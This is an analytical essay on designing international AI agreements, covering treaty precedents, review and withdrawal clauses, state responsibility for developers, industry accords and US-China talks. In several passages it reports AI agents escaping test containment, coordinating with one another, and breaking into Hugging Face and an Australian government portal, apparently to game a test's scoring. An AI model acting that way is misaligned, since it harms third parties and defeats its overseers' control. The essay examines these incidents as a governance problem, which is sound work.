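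For AI, the answer probably differs from clause to clause. Because pollution adds up, one country's deep cut can make up for another's shallow one, but no amount of restraint elsewhere would make up for a single uncontrolled superintelligence. A member with a generous training limit would be the obvious place to build it, so a training cap has to be nearly the same everywhere. Reluctant members make an agreement shallower when its terms must be uniform. Financial contributions, reporting duties and limits on a country's total stock of chips can vary much more. But broad membership will not help if the main powers disagree. A paper from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, argues that international institutions fail mainly because major states disagree about how to tackle shared problems, and that broader participation may increase deadlock.

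### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known attempt to join several aims in one security agreement. In Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help them develop it where they can. Article VI commits every member, including the five nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article X lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

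States without nuclear weapons had insisted on getting something in return for forgoing them. In 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a non-proliferation treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and the drafters later added the commitments on energy and disarmament. Linking these aims was probably not the main reason the treaty came about. Many states already wanted to keep the bomb from their neighbours, and allies such as West Germany could rely on American protection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. That work contrasts the treaty with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal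 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead.

The linked promises have also conflicted with each other. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and Iran defended its enrichment programme as a right under Article IV. An agreement on AI that rewarded members with access to the most advanced models would have the same weakness. Sharing narrow tools, or products of those models such as medicines, would be safer.

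Article VI offered a reward and also gave the treaty a further aim. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Soviet or Russian cuts, but the five powers still keep their weapons. Many other members consider this a breach of the bargain. Their frustration helped produce a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons. It has 95 signatories, according to Finke, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

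Yet almost no country has left the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003, though many governments do not recognise that withdrawal. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In 2015 a dispute over that proposal prevented their review conference from agreeing on a final document. In 2022 Russia blocked the next conference's final document over passages about a nuclear power station it had occupied in Ukraine. Neither dispute released any member from Article II, which suggests that a core promise can survive the failure of linked aims when most members value the promise for its own sake.

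### Paying for the ozone layer

The ozone layer blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and scientists warned in the 1970s that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying it. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but set no binding limits on these chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. According to Gilligan, when the protocol took effect in 1989, its members accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals involved.

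Poorer countries had used little of these chemicals and wanted refrigerators. The protocol gave them an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still stayed out because they would have had to pay for substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. It would hold $160 million for its first three years, and up to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

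Like the compensation in the invented example, the fund's payments changed the protocol's value for a poorer country from slightly negative to positive. Trade rules also encouraged countries to join, since members could not buy the restricted chemicals from non-members or, after a time, sell to them. Finke counts 197 ratifications and no withdrawals, and Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

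Unlike Article VI, the fund did not change the agreement's aim. Members could judge the protocol by the state of the ozone layer, whatever they thought about the fairness of the world economy. The fund is therefore an attractive model for people who want an AI agreement with a minimal aim but need more countries to sign it. A similar fund could help poorer countries pay for secure data centres and inspectors, or give them safe AI services in return for joining.

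The Montreal Protocol is a much weaker guide to winning over the country that leads in AI. Chemical companies were developing substitutes that let people keep their refrigerators, whereas no one has a substitute for superintelligence that would give a state the same military power without the danger. The United States has the most to give up and is also rich, so an incentive large enough to interest it would have to be something other than money, probably assurances about its security. Those assurances would bring back the questions about military power that a minimal agreement was meant to avoid.

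### Four ways to arrange the aims

Negotiators who want to prevent catastrophe and secure stability can put both aims in one agreement, split them across several, or start with one and address the other later.

| Design | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One package | States can trade a loss on one matter for a gain on another | One unacceptable clause can lose a vital member |
| A framework convention with later protocols | States can join before they agree on limits | The limits may come too late or never |
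| Separate parallel agreements | One can fail without ending the others | Trades are harder, and some matters may have no home |
| A minimal core with a review date | Limits start early, and members can revisit them | Members may disagree at the review about what the core was for |

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows a benefit and a risk of joining many aims in one agreement. Governments negotiated it from 1973 to 1982 and had to accept the whole text. Coastal states gained rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and naval powers gained secure passage through straits. The United States liked much of this but refused to sign because of the rules on mining the deep seabed. A 1994 agreement revised those rules, but the United States still has not joined the convention, though it follows most of the rest in practice. An AI treaty could survive without most countries,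 but not without the United States or China.

A framework convention sets out principles and a procedure, and members later add binding limits in protocols. Ozone diplomats took only two years to move from a convention to a protocol. Climate diplomats adopted their framework in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and global emissions have kept rising. Finke observes that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI develops quickly and exponentially. He would therefore reverse the order used for ozone, so that members of an AI agreement accepted limits at once and decided later how to lift them.

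Parallel agreements would make AI governance what scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping arrangements with no single authority above them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects this outcome and argues that it might work because governments could pursue several kinds of cooperation at once, choose different members for each, and make progress without waiting for treaties. Climate policy already works this way, through UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and coalitions of cities. But no one has to coordinate the institutions, so their work overlaps on some problems and misses others. Dissatisfied states can also choose the forum that suits them or create a rival one. The Carnegie paper cites cyberspace as a warning that discord among major powers can badly fragment such a system.

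Putting aims in separate agreements can keep a political dispute over one from ending the others. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to give notice of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement. If only New START had required notice, Russia might have stopped giving it. Similarly, an incident channel for AI could survive the collapse of a training cap if the two were in separate agreements.

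Governments can negotiate two agreements as a trade and still keep them separate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed separate agreements on missile defences and offensive missiles, with terms that required both to take effect at the same time. The agreement on offensive missiles expired after five years, while the treaty on defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A limit on AI training and a set of promises about nuclear deterrents could likewise start together, without the end of one later ending the other. This keeps much of the benefit of a combined agreement, though a state that got what it mainly wanted from one agreement could still stop honouring the other.

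### How limits on AI would end

If the core agreement has a review date, its members have to decide what to review. Finke looked for answers in the two agreements on ozone, the Paris climate agreement, the Washington Naval Treaty and five agreements on nuclear or biological weapons (START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention). None specifies when its purpose has been achieved. Several have no end date, and most let a state withdraw after giving notice, often on the grounds of extraordinary events.

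He proposes four criteria for judging a condition that would relax or end the limits. It should be accurate, so that it is met only when the danger has fallen. It should preserve enough sovereignty that governments will sign. Members should be able to verify it, and it should have a successful precedent. He ranks the criteria in that order, assuming that signatories fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war.

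None of the conditions he considers does well on every criterion. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedents, but the danger may be as great on that date as before, and developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare to race. Progress in safety research is a more accurate guide to the danger but is harder to confirm. In one test of a system's safeguards, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a method that drew harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Members could instead wait for a period without AI incidents, but systems held below a limit might behave well and reveal little about those above it. A party that wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident.

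Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which the members would have to accept. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or let the agreement end.

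A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members could resume their own work in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could build advanced AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause. A state could then still exit by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, but the general law of treaties allows this only under strict conditions.

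A four-month notice period makes sense in the case Finke describes, but less sense if the United States or China gives notice. The other country would have to assume the limits were about to end and would start preparing at once, so the agreement would lose much of its value on the first day. The notice period would then serve mainly as time for talks to save the agreement.

The five-year term has a similar weakness, because an extension requires consent and a government that wants the limits to end can reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems unlikely, a chosen group of members could decide instead. That would stop a single state from ending the limits by stalling, but a great power outside the group might not accept the decision.

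### Why members disagree about when to stop

The split described earlier, between a party that fears only loss of control and one that also fears for its security, would affect a vote on lifting the limits. Suppose that after five years each government expects economic gains worth 5 from lifting them, and assigns a loss of 100 to whatever it counts as failure. Safety research has gone well, so lifting the limits would add only 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, but it would add 8 points to the chance that one state uses its powerful and obedient systems to dominate the others for a decade.

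A government with a minimal aim compares a gain of 5 with an expected loss of 1 and votes to lift the limits. A government with an expansive aim compares the same gain with an expected loss of 9 and votes to keep them. If the sizes of the two risks were swapped, both would vote to keep the limits, because an expansive aim includes preventing catastrophe. Given the same beliefs and expected gains, a government with an expansive aim will therefore never be more willing to lift the limits together than one with a minimal aim.

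A member that cares strongly about its rank may be the first to leave. If the balance of power shifts sharply while the limits hold, it may decide that the agreement has failed and that its supreme interests are in danger. An expert council could help settle how dangerous the systems are, but not how much members should care about their rank.

Finke's conditions cover social upheaval as well as loss of control, so they would make some of this disagreement explicit. They would also make the limits harder to lift than a strict minimalist wants. A government that signed only to avoid extinction could find the limits still in place because another member was unhappy about unemployment.

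### Does a small first step lead to a larger one?

People who favour a minimal core often hope it will build trust and lead to more. The ozone agreements are the best evidence for this, because members repeatedly tightened the limits after 1987. Nuclear testing is the main counterexample. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and said they sought to end all tests. Radioactive fallout had frightened the public, and moving tests underground removed most of the fallout. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it has not entered into force.

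The two cases probably differ in whether the reasons for acting outlasted the first step. Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals encouraged companies to find substitutes, which made the next limit cheaper. The partial test ban dealt with the part of the problem that voters noticed, but the armed forces still wanted to test. A minimal agreement on AI could follow the pattern of the test ban if it ended the fear of uncontrolled systems but left governments free to compete for military advantage with permitted ones.

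A crisis may also give negotiators only one good chance. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, and Hatz reports research on how the atomic bomb made radical proposals respectable between 1944 and 1951. A minimal agreement might use up that chance. But the Baruch Plan, from the same years, was ambitious and still failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades later.

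A state can also lose bargaining power by settling one aim before another. Suppose a permanent limit on training is worth +3 to the leader and +1 to the follower, and military assurances are worth −2 to the leader and +2 to the follower. Together they are worth +1 to the leader and +3 to the follower, so both states would sign a joint agreement. If they sign the limit first, the leader already has its +3 and has no reason to accept the assurances. The follower could refuse the limit until it gets both, but the leader might still reject the assurances, and then neither would have any protection from catastrophe.

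An expiry date gives the follower a second chance to get the assurances. At renewal, the leader again stands to lose 3 and may accept the assurances to keep the limit. Until then, the two states have a working limit and gain some experience of each other's inspectors. A government with an expansive aim therefore has a good reason to accept a minimal core that expires. A government with a minimal aim should worry that a quarrel over the assurances will end the limit.

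## Where AI developers fit in an order made by states

When governments negotiate a training limit or a right of inspection, they make promises about what companies will do. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to bringing their digital technology laws into line with international law. Chesterman notes that they only called on companies to respect human rights, because companies had not signed the compact.

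There are three ways to close this gap. Each state can answer to the others for the developers on its territory. The developers can make commitments themselves, as sixteen did at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Or governments can take over the most advanced AI development, separately or in a shared project.

| | What a minimal aim asks of developers | What an expansive aim adds |
|---|---|---|
| **States answer for their developers** | Obey national limits on training, admit testers, report incidents to their own government | Keep to a pace that governments agree, keep foreign customers supplied, respect rules on copying |
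| **Developers commit directly** | Publish danger thresholds, accept outside evaluators, tell victims and other developers about incidents | Agree a common pace with competitors in other countries |
| **Governments take over or pool the work** | Follow the same limits and admit inspectors to government laboratories | Share models among members and guard them jointly against theft |

Copying here mostly means distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Thieves could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run it themselves. A government with a minimal aim need not worry about the copying of a harmless model, but it has reason to fear the theft of a dangerous one, since the thieves might remove its safeguards. The US government wants broader protection.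 EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the June executive order's goal of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". China would probably see a ban on copying as protecting the country in the lead, and ask for access to American models in return.

### When a state answers for a company

In the early twentieth century, a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border onto farms in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but Canada accepted responsibility and paid $350,000 for the damage up to 1932. An arbitration tribunal later added $78,000, and in 1941 it limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to monitor them.

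Without such an agreement, a company's conduct normally counts as the state's own only if the state directed or controlled it, gave the company public powers, or adopted the act afterwards. A state can still be at fault for doing nothing. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed more than forty British sailors. The judges found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn anyone, but they did not find that it had laid them.

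States can also agree on a stricter rule in advance. During the negotiations for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space and the United States wanted to let them in. They compromised by making each government responsible for its country's activities in space, including private ones, which it must authorise and continually supervise. An AI agreement could copy this rule. If an American developer then exceeded the training limit, China would complain to the US government, which could not deny responsibility by saying that the company had acted alone.

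An agreement between states works only if each government knows what its AI developers are doing and can stop them. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The executive order that followed in June asks developers for a month's access before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. A government that can only ask its companies for access cannot easily guarantee their conduct to a rival government.

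### Agents in other people's computers

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

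Both companies are American, so on these facts no state had wronged another. OpenAI had a duty to Hugging Face to end the intrusion, explain what the agents had done, and probably pay for any damage. The explanation came late because OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The 72-hour reporting rule in the Strategic Foresight Group's compact would have done little for Hugging Face. If the clock had started when the attack ended, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by four days without knowing it had anything to report. If the clock had started when OpenAI found out, the company could have waited until 23 July, a week after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A duty to report is only useful if developers must also monitor their agents closely enough to notice such attacks.

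Under an agreement with a minimal aim, the attack would count as a near miss, because nobody died but containment failed for hundreds of agents at once. Other governments would want the details because their own developers run similar tests. Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

The breach of the Australian health data portal also raises a question about US responsibility, because the portal belongs to a government. Australia could reasonably ask OpenAI for records of what the agent did, and ask Washington what it was doing about OpenAI. It is less clear that Washington broke any rule. Unless American officials directed the agent, the intrusion was not an American act under the general law. Australia would have to argue that the US government knew of the danger and failed to take reasonable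 steps. That argument is easier to make for intrusions after July, since Washington by then had the Hugging Face attack as a warning.

Even then, governments dispute how far such duties apply to computers. In 2015 a UN group of experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, but only as a voluntary norm. Britain argued in 2018 that international law has no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace.

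The portal breach was a safety failure, since an agent went where it had no permission to go. It was also a breach of order if order includes secure possession, whether or not the United States was legally responsible. How much such a breach damages relations depends on the victim. Australia is a close American ally and can assume it was an accident. If the agent had entered a Chinese military network, officers in Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether OpenAI had lost control of it or Washington had sent it.

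The two aims would lead to different requirements in that second case. Under a minimal aim, OpenAI would report the failure to testers so that they could judge whether more capable agents might do something far worse. Under an expansive aim, Washington would also have to tell Beijing quickly, perhaps through the new incident channel, that it had not ordered the intrusion. It would have to offer evidence, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also deny it.

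### What the companies have promised

The sixteen developers at Seoul included Zhipu AI in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates as well as the leading American companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so, and to protect unreleased weights from theft.

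These commitments cover much of what a minimal aim requires, and a Chinese developer signed them without a treaty between governments. Each company, however, chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. The number of signatories later rose to twenty, but by the end of 2025 METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the terms, which commit each company to four layers of control:

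- monitoring of its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and controls so that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them as well
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

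Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord provides no penalty, though the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims, might still act against a company that falsely claimed to have held audits. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later.

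The companies have at least set some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have board committees review compliance by the same date.

The auditors may be the weakest part of the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. American accounting once had a similar problem. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001, and in 2000 the firm earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded by putting independent board committees in charge of hiring auditors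 and creating a public body to inspect the auditors. The AI accord includes such a committee but no public body to inspect auditors.

The accord also requires less than a minimal aim probably needs. It sets no limit on training, and reports under it go to the company's own board. A company could follow all four layers without ever telling another government that its agent had entered that government's computers. The terms do not mention the pace of development, foreign access or copying, and no Chinese developer signed.

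### Could developers slow down together?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had asked for more in a 12 September essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

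Sam Altman agreed the industry needed to pace itself and promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Within days, Trump rejected guardrails on AI and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president.

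A company can admit evaluators and lose little, even if its competitors do not, but one that slows down alone may lose customers and engineers to them. If six companies each have a 90 per cent chance of honouring a joint slowdown, and they decide independently, the chance that all six honour it is about 53 per cent. In practice they would watch one another, which might encourage them all to comply or might end the slowdown as soon as one appeared to cheat.

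American antitrust law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be forming an illegal cartel, even if they mean well. Companies would probably want a government exemption or order before they coordinated, so their promises would still depend on the state.

Evaluators serve a minimal aim most directly. A slower pace also serves it if testers use the extra time to find dangers. Under an expansive aim, a common pace is also meant to ease the race between the United States and China, which includes the race between their companies. If only American companies slowed down, that would do little to end the race and the United States might lose its lead, so Amodei has good reason to include cooperation between governments on his list.

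### Laboratories that governments own or share

Governments could take ownership of AI development instead of relying on companies' promises. The United States did this with atomic energy in 1946, when a law gave the federal government ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it, although companies such as General Electric ran some of the plants under contract. A similar arrangement for AI might move the largest training runs into government data centres and keep today's engineers in their jobs.

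A government takeover could serve a minimal aim, since it would remove the commercial pressure to release a model early and leave only one owner to comply with the limits. But foreign inspectors would find it harder to enter a military laboratory than a company's, and the government would be checking its own project. A takeover would also change the legal position after an intrusion. If an agent from a government laboratory had breached the Australian portal, the United States would have had much more trouble treating the breach as a private company's mistake. Rivals might also see the takeover as a sign that Washington wanted a decisive advantage.

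A shared project could ease that fear by giving every member the same models at the same time. It would also settle questions of pace and access that an expansive agreement would otherwise have to regulate. But the precedents are discouraging. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) draws on a history by Waqar Zaidi to describe the 1930s campaign for an international air force. *The Economist* called the case for putting aviation under international control "overwhelming", but was wary of French ambitions. Many of the proposals would have put an international flag on a national air force, often that of the proposer's own country.

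In 1944 the Soviet delegation raised the idea again during talks on the future United Nations. The result was Article 43 of the UN Charter, under which members would make forces available to the Security Council through special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. A shared AI laboratory would face similar suspicions, since most of the leading developers are American and other members might see it as an American project. Any member could also copy the models and leave, so the laboratory would need strict rules on theft from the start.

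### Eighteen days without Fable

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can act against a developer. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic then needed permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

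Officials worried that people could bypass the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, and that this did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Its position was awkward because it had called that same week for a government power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic objected that this use of such a power was neither fair nor based on facts.

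The department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Anthropic had promised to deter security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), neither side explained what had changed technically.

This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order is hard to justify by a minimal aim alone. A trick that defeats a model's safeguards works equally well for criminals inside and outside the United States, so excluding foreigners would have removed only part of the danger. Anthropic's shutdown dealt with the problem more thoroughly than the order required. The order makes more sense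 as a way to keep a powerful tool from rival states, although it excluded allies too.

Those allies could reasonably have complained under an expansive agreement. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* argues that countries which build on American chips, cloud platforms and models will be tied to them for decades because switching will be costly. But a country that depends on one supplier is also exposed to every letter Washington sends that supplier. An agreement could let a government withdraw a dangerous model at once but require it to apply the same rule to its own citizens, explain the danger to other governments and restore access once the company has fixed the problem.

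### Are the developers sovereigns?

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, more than between East and West or North and South. Of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022, industry had released all but three. Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory in 2021 as the US government gave to all academic AI research outside defence. Chesterman also argues that users want restraint but cannot impose it, while companies could restrain themselves but have no interest in doing so at the expense of profit.

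He compares the companies' power to that of the East India Company, which in his account controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. But the comparison also supports the other side, because the state turned out to be stronger. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and transferred its powers to the Crown after the Indian rebellion of 1857, though by then the company had ruled much of India for decades.

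In 1977, Bull asked whether multinational companies and other organisations were returning the world to something like medieval Europe, where kings shared authority with popes and local lords. He doubted it, and one reason to agree is that governments still control the territory where companies operate. Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it received the Commerce Department's letter, and it complied the same day. OpenAI then limited the release of its own new model at the government's request, though it warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default".

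China has gone further. Its regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, in 2020 and fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion in 2021. Chesterman calls China the only state to have successfully broken up technology companies, citing Alibaba's division into six. That may be too strong, since Alibaba announced the division itself and later dropped a plan to spin off its cloud business. He is right that the campaign was very expensive for investors and that Washington might balk at the cost. The accord supports his view of Washington. Three months after the June letter, Trump was praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

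In his 2026 review essay, Chesterman gives states more credit. He accepts that they can still regulate markets and control chips, but says companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The evidence fits his view better, because governments have found it much easier to stop a developer than to direct one. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March but did not get the uses it wanted, and Anthropic sued. Chatham House recalls that Ukraine's resistance relied on Musk's Starlink satellites during the war, and that it was unclear who had the final say over their use.

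A minimal aim depends mainly on states being able to stop dangerous AI activity, which they can do if they learn of the danger in time. They may learn too late, since even OpenAI needed a week to identify its own agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. An expansive aim requires much more from developers, who would have to keep to a common pace, supply foreign customers and help governments explain accidents to each other. A government can order some of this, but it would depend on the companies' engineers to do it and to report honestly whether it was working.

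The United States and China also hold most of the power to stop a leading developer. Australia can fine OpenAI or ban its products from the Australian market, but it cannot shut down an agent running in an American data centre. To protect its health records, Australia has to rely on OpenAI's controls or on the US government's willingness to enforce them.

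## What governments have agreed since 2023

Governments have issued many joint texts on AI since the Bletchley summit of 2023, but nearly all are declarations, resolutions or accounts of talks between two leaders. No treaty obliges the United States, for example, to keep an American AI agent out of Australia's health records. The table lists the main texts. Its last column is a judgement about the terms alone, because parties that accept the same wording may want different things from it.

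| Agreement | Parties | Legal force | Stated purpose | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union | None | Identify the risks of the most capable models and respond to them | Mainly minimal |
| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | The US, Britain, the European Union and others, but not China | Binds states that ratify it | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Justice |
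| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | US and China | None | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Minimal |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members | A General Assembly resolution that sets no limits on AI | Assess the evidence and discuss governance | Could inform any aim |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | None | Spread the benefits of AI | Welfare |
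| Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing, May 2026 | US and China | None | Establish a safety protocol | Minimal |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Washington, September 2026 | US and China | None | Discuss risks and benefits, and report incidents | Mainly minimal |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026 | US and China | None, and unwritten | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Minimal, with some order |

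### From Bletchley to Delhi

At Bletchley, governments recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. No large group of governments has come closer to a shared red line, but China attended without signing. The signatories hoped to finish before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced no thresholds.

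About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J. D. Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

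A year later the United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about access to AI and its benefits. The same week, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could do both because the declaration was voluntary and created no enforcement body.

### A treaty that leaves out defence

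The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. Its members must make sure public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, and must offer people some remedy when AI harms those rights. They can apply the same duties to private companies or deal with them in other ways. Defence is outside the convention, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

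The convention would therefore do little about a military AI race or a secret government laboratory. Its aim is justice, which goes beyond order and preventing catastrophe, so it is evidence against the claim that governments can agree only on survival. But most of the states that negotiated it already had similar human rights law and were extending that law to a new technology. The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it.

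### Washington, Beijing and the UN

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. The panel's forty experts summarise research on civilian AI and may not tell governments what to do. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

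Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit continued this policy. He had spoken more warmly of rules that he and Xi might make together, telling Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). These positions are compatible because a deal with Xi gives no international body authority over American companies.

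China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In July 2025 its government published an action plan for this, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Most UN members are developing countries that want access to AI, so China would have many allies at the UN against American restrictions.

China has not agreed to slow AI development, and a central role for the UN would not necessarily require it to. A month after the action plan, its State Council set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2030. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called in Shenzhen for more communication and coordination against safety risks. A country could do all of this while developing AI as fast as it can.

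Trump openly rejected a slowdown in the days after the September summit, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The MIRI draft would require both governments to abandon their current policies. The Strategic Foresight Group's compact would require much less, but it would still need a common standard that neither government has accepted.

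### One sentence on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. But when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

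At a conference in Seoul on military AI, about sixty countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over nuclear decisions among many other principles. China declined to endorse it, but two months later Xi agreed with Biden on much the same nuclear principle.

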